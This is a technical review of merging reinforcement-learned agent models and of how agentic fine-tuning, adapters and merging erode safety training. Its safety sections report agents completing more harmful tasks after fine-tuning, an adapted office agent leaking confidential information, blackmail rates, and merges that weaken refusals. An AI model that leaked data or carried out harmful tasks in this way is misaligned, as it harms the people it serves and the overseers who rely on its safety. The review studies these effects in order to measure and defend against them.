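Merging is especially attractive for agents trained by reinforcement learning, because teaching one agent several skills jointly requires running every environment and grader together. This is much harder to organise than supervised training, where a developer can mix the examples and train once. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, January 2026) argues that existing merging methods are better suited to supervised models than to agents trained this way, and proposes Reinforced Agent Merging (RAM).

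Yuan and colleagues examined three published agents that other researchers had built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: CURE, which writes code and unit tests; ToolRL, which calls tools; and MemAgent, which answers questions about long texts. They counted a weight as changed if it had moved by more than 0.00001. By that measure, training had changed 3.2% of the weights in CURE, 46.2% in ToolRL and 54.3% in MemAgent. Supervised fine-tuning typically changes weights throughout the network. Some of the weights may appear unchanged because of rounding to a 16-bit format.

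Averaging weakens sparse changes. Suppose one of three agents raises a weight by 0.03 and the other two leave it alone. The average change is only 0.01, even though no agent lowered the weight. Yuan and colleagues call this signal dilution. To test whether it matters, they added to the base model only the changes that a single agent had made. The model improved on that agent's own tasks and lost almost nothing on the others. When they cut the same changes to a third of their size, much of the improvement disappeared.

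RAM therefore averages a weight only over the agents that changed it. A change of 0.03 made by one agent stays at 0.03. A variant called RAM+ enlarges such changes to compensate for what the agent loses where its other changes are averaged. The multiplier is

1 + r × min(ρ, 2)

where ρ is the number of weights the agent changed along with at least one other agent, divided by the number it alone changed. Yuan and colleagues set r to 0.1, so the multiplier cannot exceed 1.2, and a change of 0.03 can grow to at most 0.036. The table applies the formula to the three agents.

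| Agent | Weights changed | Share of these that no other agent changed | RAM+ multiplier | A lone change of 0.03 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3.2% | 6.3% | 1.20 | 0.036 |
| Tool use | 46.2% | 40.8% | 1.15 | 0.034 |
| Memory | 54.3% | 47.5% | 1.11 | 0.033 |

Training changed the fewest weights in the coding agent, but RAM protects that agent least. Almost 94% of the weights changed in the coding agent were also changed in another agent, and RAM averages those changes. The larger multiplier makes up for this only if every changed weight contributes about equally to the agent's skill, which the formula assumes for simplicity.

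Dilution also affects some older methods more than others. TIES ignores zeros when it averages, so a change made by only one model keeps its full size if it survives trimming. However, trimming can remove many of a model's changes. If TIES keeps the largest 20% of entries in each difference, the memory agent loses about 63% of its changes and the coding agent loses none.

### The test on Qwen2.5-7B

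Yuan and colleagues compared the merged models on twelve measures. Four use LiveBench and LiveCodeBench to score the programs and unit tests that a model writes. Another four come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard and require several tool calls at once. The last four require finding facts in mostly irrelevant texts of 7,000 to 64,000 tokens. The table averages each group of four.

| Model | Coding | Tool calls | Long texts | All twelve |
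|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.3 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 48.70 |
| Coding agent | 40.7 | 52.3 | 55.0 | 49.35 |
| Tool agent | 35.5 | 73.6 | 53.3 | 54.16 |
| Memory agent | 40.8 | 53.6 | 78.9 | 57.77 |
| Task arithmetic | 42.1 | 61.6 | 71.1 | 58.28 |
| TIES | 41.5 | 62.4 | 76.2 | 60.02 |
| DARE, then addition | 41.2 | 73.6 | 75.2 | 63.33 |
| RAM | 41.9 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 64.82 |
| RAM+ | 42.8 | 77.1 | 79.7 | 66.55 |

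RAM+ scored almost nine points above the best single agent and three above the best earlier merge. The single agents are easy to beat, though, because each was trained for only one of the three areas. Sending each task to the agent trained for it would average about 64.4. RAM matches that figure and RAM+ beats it by about two points, with one model to store and run instead of three.

The evidence that the merged model surpasses its specialists is weaker. RAM+ beat the tool agent by 3.5 points on tool calls, but most of that lead comes from a 24-question subset, where RAM+ answered 17 correctly and the tool agent 14. In coding, the memory agent was already as good as the coding agent, so the merge had two good models to draw on. Yuan and colleagues tried five values of r on the same benchmarks, and 0.1 gave the best average. The other non-zero values scored between 65.35 and 65.83, so part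 of RAM+'s lead over RAM may come from picking the best of several noisy results.

The coding and tool-call tests also grade single responses, so they are weak evidence that a merged model can complete long agent tasks.

RAM merged the models in 75 seconds, while the version of DARE in the table took more than five times as long. RAM also did little harm to general instruction-following in a second experiment, in which Yuan and colleagues merged mathematics, search and tool agents built from Llama-3.2-3B. On IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, TIES and both versions of DARE lost about 11 points relative to the base, RAM lost 2.5 and simple addition lost 1.1. They did not test RAM on models larger than 7 billion parameters.

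### Comparison with joint training on AppWorld

Researchers who merge downloaded agents usually can't compare the result with joint training, because they don't have the original training data and environments. In July 2026, McClendon reported an experiment that allows this comparison. He used reinforcement learning on AppWorld's simulated apps to train three rank-16 adapters for Qwen3-8B, one on tasks of difficulty 1, one on difficulty 2, and one on both. He then added each of the first two adapters to a separate copy of the base model, merged the resulting models with TIES and RAM+, and tested everything on 168 new tasks.

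| Model | Tasks completed | Share of 168 | Average share of checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 11 | 6.6% | not reported |
| Difficulty-1 adapter | 21 | 12.5% | 0.379 |
| Difficulty-2 adapter | 23 | 13.7% | 0.523 |
| TIES merge | 24 | 14.3% | 0.446 |
| RAM+ merge | 26 | 15.5% | 0.459 |
| Joint training | 27 | 16.1% | 0.539 |

There was no detectable difference in completed tasks between the two merging methods, or between either merge and joint training. The joint model solved 14 tasks that the RAM+ merge failed, and the merge solved 13 that the joint model failed. Given those 27 disagreements, the true difference could plausibly be anything from about five points in favour of merging to about seven in favour of joint training. The joint model gained 9.5 points over the base, so merging could be as good as joint training or could lose most of that gain.

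The merges compare less favourably in the last column of the table, which gives the share of checks passed (AppWorld runs several on each task). The jointly trained model and the difficulty-2 adapter alone each passed a significantly larger share than either merge. Both merges scored close to 0.451, the midpoint between the scores of the two adapters they combine. McClendon warns against reading much into this, because the merges completed slightly more tasks than the difficulty-2 adapter and each model comes from a single training run. But one would expect averaging to produce a score near the midpoint, and the result suggests that counting completed tasks may hide a real loss.

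McClendon also measured the angle between the two adapters' weight differences, using the cosine

cos(τ₁, τ₂) = (τ₁ · τ₂) / (|τ₁| |τ₂|)

which is 1 if the differences point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The result was between 0.06 and 0.10, so the differences were nearly orthogonal. Where both adapters had changed a weight, they moved it in the same direction only 52% of the time, about as often as chance. The small amount of agreement was real, however. Random adapters of the same shape had cosines below 0.0001, and the cosine for the trained pair rose from 0.002 to 0.103 over nine rounds of training. Two stages of the same adapter's training had a cosine of about 0.8.

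Orthogonal changes barely interfere, but averaging still weakens both. If two differences are equally large and have a cosine of 0.1, their average contains each at 55% of its original strength. RAM should prevent this, but it helps little with adapters. An adapter changes almost every entry of the matrices it corrects, so two adapters for the same matrices overlap heavily whether or not they learned anything in common. In McClendon's models, about 65% of the changed weights overlapped. RAM treats these as shared and averages them, so it behaves much like the simpler methods. The advantage that Yuan and colleagues found for RAM may therefore not carry over to the adapter files that people commonly publish.

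The AppWorld merge was also an easy case in that both adapters were trained to use the same apps through the same harness and differed only in the difficulty of their training tasks. Agents from different publishers will often have less in common.

### Agents with different tools and formats

Feng and colleagues merged three agents that work in quite different environments. Each was built from Qwen3-8B and trained to imitate recorded runs. One handled airline and retail customers, another moved information between office programs, and the third shopped online and operated a computer. The table shows results for customer service (τ-bench) and office work (OfficeBench), and the average over six sets of tasks, including two that none of the agents had trained for.

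| Model | Customer service | Office work | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.0 | 2.9 | 24.0 |
| Best agent for each set | 43.8 | 37.5 | 44.2 |
| Plain averaging | 19.1 | 49.8 | 41.8 |
| Task arithmetic | 22.5 | 15.5 | 29.3 |
| TIES | 20.0 | 43.3 | 36.2 |
| ARM | 28.5 | 44.9 | 44.6 |

Every merge hurt customer service performance. The best method in the table scored below the untrained base on this skill, so the merged model had lost more than the specialist had learned. Two other methods kept the base's score of about 32, but they scored under 4 on office work, close to the base's score there, so they had added little of either skill. However, office work scores exceeded the specialist's in three of the four merges shown.

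These rankings may not hold for another model. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, plain averaging scored 4.8 on office work, compared with 40.0 for the specialist.

Agents are vulnerable to merging because their harnesses accept only certain formats. A person can still use a slightly garbled answer, but a misplaced quotation mark can make an agent fail an entire task. In one office task, a merged Qwen2.5 model had to find the three best students in a spreadsheet and schedule meetings for them. It wrote a plausible command but put it as text inside another field, where the harness could not read it. The model then tried to report that it was stuck, again in an invalid format, and the task failed. The merged model's final output was unreadable in 9 of 106 office tasks.

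Feng and colleagues designed ARM to repair such errors. It builds several merges, runs them on recorded tasks and identifies which units are most active when the model writes a tool call or final answer. It selects the merge whose most active units best match those of the specialists. For skills that are still weak, it copies in units from the relevant specialist, except where another skill depends on the unit it would replace. In the office tasks, this reduced the failures from nine to five. ARM doesn't train the model, but it requires recorded runs from every environment, and Feng and colleagues used 1,240.

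Example inputs also mattered in a larger comparison. In *Exploring Information Seeking Agent Consolidation*, Yan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 merging methods on three agents: one that searches the open web, one that searches long documents and one that searches a fixed collection of texts. Each agent had learned from 4,500 recorded runs. Yan and colleagues built the agents from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, once by full fine-tuning and once as adapters. Their overall score drops sharply if a merged model fails at any of the three jobs. It also rates each method relative to the others, so scores are best compared within a column.

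| Method | Full fine-tuning | Adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training on all the runs | 71.1 | 67.3 |
| RegMean++ | 67.5 | 70.2 |
| WUDI | 66.2 | 8.5 |
| TIES | 54.6 | 53.7 |
| Plain averaging | 53.0 | 55.6 |
| DARE | 51.2 | 52.0 |
| RAM+ | 46.3 | 56.1 |

RegMean++ was the only merging method that stayed close to joint training throughout. It runs a small set of unlabelled examples through the agents and calculates, for each matrix, the weights whose outputs best match those of all the agents. RAM+ did worse than plain averaging on the fully fine-tuned agents and about the same on the adapters. These agents learned by imitation, while RAM is meant for reinforcement learning, so this doesn't contradict the results of Yuan and colleagues. But someone who downloads an agent may not know how its publisher trained it.

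WUDI is designed to reduce interference between the agents' main directions of weight change. It worked well on fully fine-tuned models but almost destroyed the performance of merged adapters. According to Yan and colleagues, each adapter has only a few strong directions, mostly unrelated to those of the other adapters, and WUDI removes some that the skills depend on.

Similar agents also merged better than dissimilar ones. After plain averaging of the fully fine-tuned models, accuracy on a hard web-search test fell only from the web agent's 21.0% to 18.5%, while accuracy on a test of searching the fixed collection fell from the collection-search agent's 48.0% to 18.6%. The web and document agents use tools in similar ways, so their changes may reinforce each other and outweigh those of the collection-search agent. With RegMean++, the merged model still scored 44.3% on the collection-search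 test.

Merging has one consistent advantage over joint training, which is that it better preserves skills the agents were not trained on. Joint training made the model worse at mathematics and programming, and the loss was largest with adapters, at 7.9 and 12.8 points. RegMean++ lost 2.5 and 7.3 points with adapters, and some other merges lost nothing. A model trained on the three jobs in turn did even worse, and by the end it had lost 74% of its accuracy on the web tasks it had learned first.

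### Merging inside a developer's own training

Developers who control every model in a merge can avoid some of these problems. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that operates computers, phones and games by looking at the screen. It has 230 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time. Its developers decided against joint reinforcement learning because the environments differed too much in their actions and in the length of their tasks, which made training unstable and expensive. They trained a single starting model on examples and made several copies. They then used reinforcement learning to train each copy on a different kind of task, such as finding information through a browser, doing general work on websites or playing games. The final model is a weighted average of the copies.

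The developers report that the merged model performs almost as well as the best specialist in each area, with no further training. Their account of the merge doesn't include before-and-after scores, so the size of the remaining loss is unknown. They used plain averaging, which did poorly in several of the academic tests. It may work better here because the specialists were copied from a recent shared model that had already learned the basic actions and formats, so their separate training had less to change.

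The *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) from Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, gives scores before and after merging. Ant Group merged three specialist models, trained respectively to locate items on a screen, use websites and use phone apps. The 30-billion-parameter specialists scored 71.0% on finding items in professional software and 75.5% on AndroidWorld, a test of phone tasks. Weighted averaging reduced these scores to 68.1% and 73.2%, while TIES gave 69.6% and 77.6%. The gain on AndroidWorld is only two or three of its 116 tasks, so the safest reading is that TIES caused little loss in either area. Ant Group published the weights of the TIES model, so at least one publicly available open-weight agent has already been made partly by merging.

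### Merges with medical, legal and other specialists

Merging an agent-tuned model with a medical or legal model could produce a model more useful than either, if it kept both the agent skills and the specialist knowledge. There is little evidence on this combination, and the closest experiments each leave out part of it.

Tang and colleagues come closest, having added a tool-use skill to models trained on unfamiliar online services. They found that the weight changes from learning facts and from reinforcement learning were nearly orthogonal. Both abilities survived at least in part, since the models completed more requests and could not have done so without still knowing the services. But each model had learned only a modest amount, all of it descriptions of services. A medical or legal model may have had far more training on its subject, which would put it further from the shared base and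 increase the maximum damage that averaging could do.

For medicine, *MMedExpert-R1* (2026) merges models that learned medical knowledge from examples with one that learned clinical reasoning by reinforcement learning, but it doesn't add the skill of using tools over many steps. *MergeBench* (2025) tests merging specialist models for mathematics, coding, several languages, instruction-following and safety, built on Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Merging worked better on stronger base models, but the merged models still did worse in the specialists' own fields than a model trained on all the fields together. The language merges in the previous section transferred chat or reasoning skills, so they don't test merging for multi-step tool use either.

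A specialist model may also have lost agent skills that its base model had. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) studies Goedel Prover, a model trained so heavily on formal mathematical proofs that it had stopped making valid tool calls. Training it on 100 recorded agent runs brought back much of the ability, so the specialist training had apparently suppressed the skill without erasing it. On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, the model recovered to 94% of the base model's level, although the runs contained nothing related to that test. It also proved more theorems when it could use tools, but it still tended to call them when none was needed.

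This recovery came from training, so it doesn't show that adding an agent's weight difference would work as well. It does show that brief training is an alternative to merging. Training may be the better choice for anyone who can collect 100 good runs, because two large sets of weight changes may not combine well. A researcher could test this by building a legal model and an agent from the same base, then comparing their merge with a briefly trained legal model. The test should include legal questions, ordinary agent tasks and legal work that requires tools, because a merged model could pass the first two and still fail to use its legal knowledge while acting as an agent.

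## What agentic fine-tuning and merging do to safety training

Training a model on harmless agent tasks can make it more likely to carry out harmful ones. Agent adapters usually attach to a model whose safety training has already taught it to refuse harmful requests and act within limits. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of that training's effect remains after fine-tuning on harmless data.

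### Harmless training and harmful tasks

Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on demonstrations of web and coding tasks. The web agents learned to click and type on web pages, and the coding agents learned to solve problems by writing and running Python. The researchers also made coding agents from two closed models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

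They tested the web agents on 165 ordinary tasks from WebArena-Lite and 63 harmful tasks, such as buying illegal goods or posting abuse, from WebDojo, a set of imitation websites they built. They tested the coding agents on 124 household chores in a text simulation and 2,085 dangerous programming tasks from RedCode-Exec, such as deleting a critical system file. Each cell gives the rate before and after fine-tuning.

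| Agent | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| Web, GLM-4 9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Web, Qwen2.5 7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Code, Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| Code, GLM-4 9B | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
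| Code, Qwen2.5 7B | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| Code, GPT-4o-mini | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Code, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

For Gemini, success on harmless tasks rose by 33 percentage points, completion of harmful tasks rose by 28 points and refusals fell by 17.

Lost refusals explain only part of the rise in harmful completions. The Qwen web agent completed 9 of the 63 harmful tasks before training and 36 afterwards, even though its refusals rose from 2 to 8. Before training, it had mostly tried and failed. Gemini's refusals fell by 17 points while its harmful completions rose by 28, so at least 11 points came from tasks that it had previously attempted without success. A base model can therefore look safe on agent tests because it lacks the skill to complete harmful tasks, and agent training gives it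 that skill.

The sizes of these effects are approximate. The web results come from only 63 tasks, and the web agents' prompt included an instruction to try not to reject the user's demands, which probably lowered refusals throughout. Another table in the same paper lists a harmful completion rate of 76.2% and no refusals for the fine-tuned Llama web agent. But harmful completions rose for all eight agents.

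### How a response begins

A language model generates each token based on the ones before it, so the opening words strongly influence whether a response will be a refusal. Every refusal by the original Llama model on WebDojo began with "I cannot", and 86% of its refusals on RedCode-Exec began with "I can't". Demonstrations of harmless tasks start the task immediately. After training on them, Llama gave a high probability to words that start an action, even when the task was harmful.

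To test this explanation, Hahm and colleagues made the fine-tuned Llama agent begin every response with "I can't". It then refused every harmful web task, but its success on harmless web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. In coding, the same opening raised refusals only from 2.6% to 11.1%, so the first words can't be the full explanation there.

The fine-tuned models still seemed to detect harmful requests. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Averaged over the text of the harmful web tasks, the probe's score indicated harm in all three open models, but at the last token before the response it indicated no harm. Agent training may have weakened the link between detecting harm and refusing, while leaving detection largely intact.

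Their remedy, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), starts every response with a sentence that commits the agent to helping with safe tasks and refusing harmful ones. Another language model proposes candidate sentences. Software tries each one on a handful of tasks and scores it by adding the rate at which the agent accepts harmless tasks to the rate at which it refuses harmful ones. The best sentences serve as examples for the next round of proposals, and PING uses the highest-scoring one. With closed models, where outsiders can't write the start of a response, the sentence goes at the end of the user's prompt instead.

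PING raised refusals of harmful tasks by an average of 68 points for web agents and 45 for coding agents. Success on harmless tasks fell by an average of 1.8 points, and by no more than five for any agent. The Gemini agent refused 69.5% of harmful tasks with PING, and its success on harmless tasks dropped from 83.9% to 79.0%. Even with PING, the Llama and Qwen coding agents refused only 36% and 30% of harmful tasks. Adding WildGuard, a separate model that screens requests, raised both to about 39%. PING also depends on the harness to insert the sentence, so the protection can't be included in an adapter file, and a user can leave the sentence out.

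Reinforcement learning can do similar damage. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, trained Qwen and Llama models to answer factual questions with a search tool. When asked in the normal way, the trained models refused harmful requests as often as the originals, and often turned the request into a harmless search, for example about the legal consequences of a crime. But when a search came before the model could refuse, the trained models looked for far more harmful material than the originals and kept doing so over several steps. The reward had favoured searches that closely match the question, which is useful only when the question is harmless.

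Yang and colleagues then added a penalty to the reward whenever the model's internal activity during a search moved in a direction associated with harmful searches. This brought search safety back to the original level without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions. Unlike PING, the penalty acts during training and its effect is stored in the weights, so a publisher could distribute the benefit in an adapter.

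### Training data with the harmful actions removed

Publishers often use a language model to write the runs that their agent will imitate, and an obvious precaution is to delete any harmful steps. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) tested this by training adapters for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on sets of about 1,000 runs. For the first set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote runs in which an agent does an ordinary job but also takes harmful steps, such as slowing down another program or using resources without permission. Gemini then removed those steps to make the second set. Gemini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each wrote one of the other two sets, which were harmless from the start. Dixit also used ToolACE, the public collection of tool calls, for comparison.

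Each adapted model then acted as an office agent in a scenario from Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment suite that gave it a goal and an opportunity to leak confidential information.

| Training data | Runs in which the model leaked |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Harmful steps included | 24.9% |
| Harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude | 11.0% |
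| ToolACE | 7.3% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference. Dixit concludes that the request for bad behaviour had affected each whole run, including the steps that look innocent. The tool names showed no sign of it, and the experiment doesn't show whether the effect is in the wording of the calls or in their order. The harmless Gemini runs alone produced more than half of the total increase, so bad intent in the data explains only part of it.

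Each rate comes from 1,000 attempts at one scenario with one prompt, so the differences are precise for this scenario, but it is unclear how far they extend to others. In a related scenario, the blackmail rate stayed below 3% for every version, and none of the models schemed in a separate set of tests. The training runs also contained only tool calls, whereas most agents reason in words between their actions.

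### Harm that general safety tests miss

The adapted models in Dixit's experiment all lost similar amounts on general safety benchmarks, which cover toxic language, gender bias, truthfulness and hazardous knowledge. The only clear exception was a larger rise in hazardous knowledge for the model trained on harmful steps. The adapted models' general knowledge scores did not fall. These benchmarks would have given someone choosing between the adapters little warning that one leaked more than three times as often as another. The search models trained by Yang and colleagues pose the same problem, since they would have looked as safe as the originals on a test of ordinary refusals.

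An agent can also do harm while carrying out a legitimate request. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to increase a patient's medication without naming the dose. Qwen2.5-7B guessed a dose and entered it. Refusing outright would not help the patient either. The safe response is to look up what is known and ask.

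Plaut used ToolEmu, a set of 144 such tasks. One language model simulates the tools, and another scores each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The four open-weight models in the main experiment had all had safety training from their developers, but they scored between 1.4 and 1.7 for safety because they tended to act at the first opportunity. GPT-5 scored 2.6. Safety training aimed at conversation may not have taught the open-weight models to act carefully with tools.

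Because these models had little agent safety to lose, Plaut first trained adapters to make them safer, then trained them further for helpfulness alone. The share of the safety gain that survived is

persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

where S_safe, S_help and S_both are the safety scores after safety training only, helpfulness training only, and one followed by the other. A value of 0 means that the second stage wiped out the first, and 1 means that it did no harm. The average was 0.84, with values from 0.64 to 1.05 across the models and settings. When Plaut reversed the order, almost none of the helpfulness gain survived the safety training.

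Plaut's result is the best evidence that agent training need not undo safety, but it comes from a narrower situation than the one Hahm and colleagues studied. The safety training used the same kind of tasks as the helpfulness training, while a developer's safety training mostly concerns requests in conversation. Plaut also can't rule out that the helpfulness training was too weak to change much.

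### What merging does to refusals

Safety training changes a model's weights, and merging can dilute that change like any other. Suppose a weight was 0.50 after pretraining and 0.54 after the developer trained the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If two agents are both built from the finished model, they start from 0.54, so averaging them keeps the developer's change, and only the agents' own changes can disturb it. If one agent was built from the pretrained model instead, the average starts from 0.52, which keeps only half of the developer's change.

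In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) mixed the earlier and finished versions of the same models in steps of 10%. They wanted to make the models less overconfident, but they also ran two safety tests. The table gives scores on ToxiGen, a dataset of implicit hate speech, where higher is safer, and on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions.

| Share of finished model | Gemma 3 12B, ToxiGen | Gemma 3 12B, IFEval | Qwen2.5 7B, ToxiGen |
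|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43.2 | 19.4 | 60.3 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 47.5 | 58.5 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 76.2 | 58.1 |
| 100% | 86.4 | 77.1 | 82.8 |

With only 10% of the earlier weights, Gemma lost less than one point on instruction following but 28 points on ToxiGen. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, rose slightly, so checking only whether the merged model still worked would have missed the drop on ToxiGen. Scores on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, moved by about four points or less.

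Hu and colleagues argue that a merge adds no new risk because it is at least as safe as the earlier version, which anyone can already download. Their own figures don't quite support this. Every Qwen merge scored slightly below the earlier version on ToxiGen, although the gaps are small enough to be noise. A more serious objection is that the earlier version of Gemma can barely follow instructions, while the 90% merge follows them almost as well as the finished model. A less safe model is more useful to a malicious user if it also follows instructions. Neither safety test measures refusals, so refusals could have declined by more or less than the ToxiGen scores.

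When a merge keeps the finished model as its base, the effect on safety depends on what is added. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, added two kinds of weight difference to safety-trained models, one from harmless mathematics training and one from a public model with its refusals deliberately weakened. On the two models with strong safety training, the mathematics difference did not increase harmful answers to a fixed list of requests, but the other difference increased them steadily as its strength rose. On a third model, with weaker safety training, both increased harmful answers. Four merging algorithms gave nearly the same results, so what was added mattered far more than which algorithm was used.

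A fixed list of requests was also a poor predictor of how well the merged models resisted a determined attacker. Ma and colleagues found that Qwen merges and Llama merges looked equally safe on the list, but attackers who varied their approach succeeded much more often against the Qwen merges. The unmerged Qwen model had the same weakness, so the merges probably inherited it.

Merging can also strengthen refusals, sometimes at the expense of another skill. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) combined a model trained to refuse with one trained to classify requests. The merged model kept the refusals but largely lost the ability to classify. The weight changes from the two kinds of training were nearly at right angles, so they did not directly conflict, but the refusal changes were four to five times larger in each layer and dominated the merge. Weight changes from agent training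 might dominate those from safety training in the same way if they are much larger, though the experiment did not test this.

### Restoring safety by merging

If fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals, mixing the original back in may recover them. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, trained rank-8 adapters on four harmless subjects, including tool use, and then computed

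merged model = (1 − λ) × original + λ × fine-tuned

The value of λ was chosen by performance on the new task. Fine-tuning increased harmful answers in every combination of model and task. Merging often reduced them to near the original level while keeping the improvement on the task. It also recovered much of the general instruction-following ability lost in fine-tuning.

For an adapter, this merge simply reduces its strength. The fine-tuned weights are the original W plus a correction ΔW, so the formula reduces to W + λΔW. A user who loads the adapter alongside the base model can get the same effect without merging by lowering the scaling number α. Raising α is just as easy, and in the grafting experiments doing so brought out misbehaviour that was almost absent at normal strength.

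How much agent skill would survive is uncertain. Farn and colleagues scored tool use by how closely the text of a call matched a reference answer, and did not run the calls or test harmful agent tasks. When Yuan and colleagues scaled an agent's weight changes down to a third of their size, the agent lost much of its skill, so a λ low enough to restore refusals could also make the model a poor agent.

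Other methods try to add safety back without weakening the new skill. *LSSF* (2026) extracts the main low-rank components of a safety-trained model's weight change and adds them to the fine-tuned model. This improved safety after both adapter training and full fine-tuning. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) puts the safety training in an adapter and reports that this reduces the model's general ability less than applying safety training to all its weights. The graft that almost eliminated blackmail in a Nemotron model also made an agent safer by adding a weight difference.

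### Adapters compared with full fine-tuning

Unlike full fine-tuning, an adapter leaves the base model's file untouched, but this gives the model's safety training no special protection while the adapter is loaded. Even a small adapter can change how a response begins, because that requires shifting the probabilities of only a few tokens.

Adapter training weakened safety in some studies and strengthened it in others. *HyperSafe* (2026) found that LoRA training on ordinary tasks raised the average rate of harmful responses from 1–5% to 19–31%, depending on the benchmark. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found that LoRA training on harmless data raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) pooled many fine-tuned models and found no consistent effect on safety. LoRA tended to do better than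 methods that train an artificial prompt, but results varied with the base model, and Llama was the most stable.

Adapters may disturb safety less than full fine-tuning does. *LSSF* describes fully fine-tuned models as more sensitive to changes in their parameters. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, found that harmless LoRA training often preserved safety as well as or better than fuller fine-tuning, and that the loss of safety grew as the rank rose from 4 to 16. The *SPQR* results may not carry over to agents, because many agent adapters have a rank above 16 and image generators don't choose actions or use tools.

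There is less direct evidence for agents. Dixit's adapters increased leaking even when trained on harmless runs, while Plaut's preserved most of an earlier safety gain. Plaut did not have enough memory to repeat the experiment with full fine-tuning. Results at ranks 16 and 64 were about the same, which suggests that rank made little difference within that range. Hahm and colleagues don't report whether they trained adapters or whole models, so their large safety losses don't help compare the two methods.

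A fair comparison would train the same agent both ways and test the safety of the two versions when they succeed equally often on harmless tasks. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues for this general approach in its title. Without this matching, an adapter that had learned less could appear safer only because it failed at harmful tasks as well as useful ones.

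A good safety result for the base model is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe with an adapter loaded. A bad result for the base model is more informative, because the weakness may well persist under the adapter, as it did in the Qwen merges. The combination needs its own test in the harness that users will run. That test should include some legitimate tasks that call for caution, and it should count refusals and harmful completions separately.

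## Inferring what an adapter does from its weights

Public repositories now host hundreds of thousands of adapters (Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues, *Adapters as Data*, 2026), so testing each one with its base model would be a huge job. The publishers' descriptions are a poor substitute for testing. In a project on finding adapters that produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute examined 63,288 adapters for image generators on one large platform and found that only 21% came with a detailed record of their training (Africa, Heine and colleagues, *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, 2026). A repository or regulator might therefore want software that analyses an adapter's weights and reports whether they confer agent skill, without running the model.

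### Different matrices with the same effect

The first obstacle is that the same change to a model can be stored in many ways. An adapter's effect depends on the product BA, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. Suppose one rank-1 file holds the column B = (2, 0) and the row A = (3, 1), while another holds B = (1, 0) and A = (6, 2). Both products are the matrix with rows (6, 2) and (0, 0), so the two files change the model identically, although three of their four numbers differ.

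At rank 1, multiplying the column by any non-zero number and dividing the row by it gives another equivalent pair. At higher ranks there is more freedom. For any invertible r × r matrix G,

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

so G can mix the adapter's r columns together as long as its inverse unmixes the rows. A program that compares raw files can easily miss that two adapters do the same thing.

### Networks that ignore the choice of factors

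Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) carried out the first extensive study of this problem in *Learning on LoRAs*. They trained thousands of adapters on known data, then trained other networks to predict facts about each adapter from its weights. Of the image adapters, 3,900 each learned to draw one celebrity from 21 photographs, and 2,046 learned different subsets of ten image classes. Another 2,000 adapters, for a Qwen2 language model with 1.5 billion parameters, each learned from science questions drawn from a random subset of 19 sources.

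Their main design, GL-net, has two learned matrices, Φ and Ψ, for each matrix that the adapter corrects. It computes

(ΦB)(AΨᵀ) = Φ(BA)Ψᵀ

Φ shrinks B to about 32 rows, and Ψᵀ shrinks A to about 32 columns. Multiplying the two results gives a matrix of roughly 32 by 32 numbers, which an ordinary network takes as input. Replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A leaves this matrix unchanged because G cancels. Computing BA directly would also remove the ambiguity, but that product is far larger. The table below compares GL-net with four simpler designs. R² is the share of the variation in test scores that the predictions account for.

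| What the network reads | Celebrity's attributes | Classes of picture | Sources of science questions | Science test score (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw A and B | 72.4% | 49.6% | 51.6% | 0.11 |
| A and B rotated to match a template | 87.2% | 87.8% | 55.0% | 0.97 |
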